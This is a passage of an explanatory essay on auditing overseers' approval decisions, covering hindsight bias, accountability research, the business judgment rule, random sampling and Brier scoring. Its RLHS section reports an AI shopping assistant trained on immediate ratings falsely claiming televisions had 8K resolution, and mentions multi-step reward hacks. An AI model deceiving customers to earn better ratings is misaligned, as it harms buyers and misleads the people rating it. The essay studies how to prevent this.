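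El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web from the right date. For an audit, that means giving the judge a copy of the company's records as they stood at approval and blocking its access to everything else, including later incident reports. The company has to save those copies before it knows which approvals it will audit.

### Answering for the process

Overseers may decide differently depending on whether they expect to have to justify how things turned out (outcome accountability) or how they made the decision (process accountability). The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments on accountability.

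In a 1985 experiment, Tetlock had people read an essay and infer its writer's opinions. People tend to assume that a writer believes what the essay argues, even if they know that someone else chose the position. Participants who expected to justify their conclusions were less prone to this mistake, but only if they were told about the requirement before reading the essay. An organization that wants careful reviews should therefore tell reviewers, before they open the file, that they will have to explain their grades.

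Accountability does not always improve judgment. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people don't know what their audience wants to hear, and the audience cares about accuracy and how they reached their conclusions. An overseer who knows her manager hates failures can satisfy him by refusing anything risky, without thinking hard.

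Later work by Tetlock's group gives a reason to judge people by their results too. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. The process group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

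This suggests that process accountability alone can leave people following a respectable method that doesn't work. It doesn't contradict the case against grading single decisions by results, because the forecasters stated probabilities on many questions, so luck could average out. Process accountability also takes time, since someone has to write the explanations and someone else has to read them.

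American company law limits how far courts can second-guess directors. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. Shareholders who can't overcome this presumption generally lose, however much money the decision cost. In 2009, for example, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should pay for failing to protect the bank from losses on subprime mortgages.

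The rule does not protect directors who fail to inform themselves. In 1985, Delaware's highest court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting without studying the agreement. Their process could count against them even though shareholders had received far more than the market price for their shares.

A company could adopt a similar presumption for its overseers. It would treat an approval as sound if the overseer had no conflict of interest, read the relevant warnings and recorded realistic odds, unless a reviewer could show otherwise. Overseers would then have less reason to refuse good proposals out of fear. The drawback is that some poor decisions with tidy records would go uncorrected, and overseers might spend more effort on the records than on the decisions.

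### When seeing consequences helps

There is also a good argument for showing evaluators more of the consequences. Developers often train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes replies that people rate highly more common. Someone who rates a shopping assistant right after a conversation must guess whether the purchase will turn out well. The assistant can influence that guess, so training may reward it for raising false hopes.

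*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation to prevent this. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the customer does and what follows, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the simulation. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. An assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of them did, while one trained with simulated consequences said that none did.

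Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator during training, then tested the assistants with 200 people. Participants chose whether to buy something, rated the assistant from 1 to 5, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. A buyer's benefit was −1 if the product didn't meet their requirements. If it did, the benefit was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable option, up to 1. Buying nothing counted as 0.

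| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning more | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so immediate feedback could not have revealed which assistant was misleading people.

But luck had very little to do with these consequences. When the assistant spoke, it already had the information on whether the television had 8K resolution. Evaluators were right to use the result because it revealed something about the assistant's conduct that they couldn't otherwise see.

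If an overseer already knows that a change to billing software has a 2% chance of failing, a simulated failure would tell her nothing new about the proposal but could still lead her to give it a low rating. She would be better off seeing 100 simulations at once, of which about two would fail, because together they would show her the odds.

The simulator also has to get those odds roughly right. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to mislead people, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells them. But if the simulator wrongly made 20% of billing changes fail, evaluators would still learn to reject changes that are worth making. Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding simulated results can bring back multi-step hacks, which is a problem even if the simulator is accurate.

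People in the study who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. An assistant that talked them out of a good purchase could therefore escape criticism, just as an overseer can when she refuses a good proposal.

### Sampling and scoring

Gordon lists adding more incidents to an analysis as one way to correct for biased judgments, and the fairest way to choose them is at random. In the earlier example, 38 of 1,000 approvals failed, and 80 of the 962 that succeeded were unsound. An auditor could review all 38 failures and 200 randomly chosen successes. On average, about 17 of those 200 would be unsound, and multiplying by 962/200 gives an estimate of about 80 among all the successes. The estimated share of successes that were unsound would usually be within four percentage points of the true 8%.

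Sampling also makes blinding more effective. Only 16% of these 238 files would be failures, so reviewers couldn't assume they had been given a file because something went wrong. The main drawback is the extra work. At half an hour per file, reviewing the 200 successes would take 100 hours, and most of those files would contain nothing wrong.

Auditors can use results more directly by scoring an overseer's stated probabilities over many cases. A single score is no better than any other judgment by results. An overseer who correctly gave a change a 2% chance of failure gets a poor Brier score of 0.96 if it fails, while a colleague who said 50% gets 0.25. But over many changes with a true risk of 2%, the first overseer will average about 0.02 and the second 0.25. An overseer gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating the risk.

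For rare failures, the Brier score can hide a serious error. If an overseer always says 2% when the true risk is 6%, her score will average 0.0580, compared with 0.0564 for someone who always says 6%. The scores are almost the same, although she has underestimated the risk by two-thirds. Comparing the total number of failures with the number she predicted makes the error much clearer.

Good scores don't prove good reasoning either. *WorldReasoner* (2026) argues that a forecasting model may have memorized the answers, so researchers should assess its evidence and reasoning as well as its accuracy. The scores also cover only the actions that an overseer approves. To test her forecasts about the actions she refuses, a company would have to carry out some of them on a copy of its systems, where a failure would do no harm.
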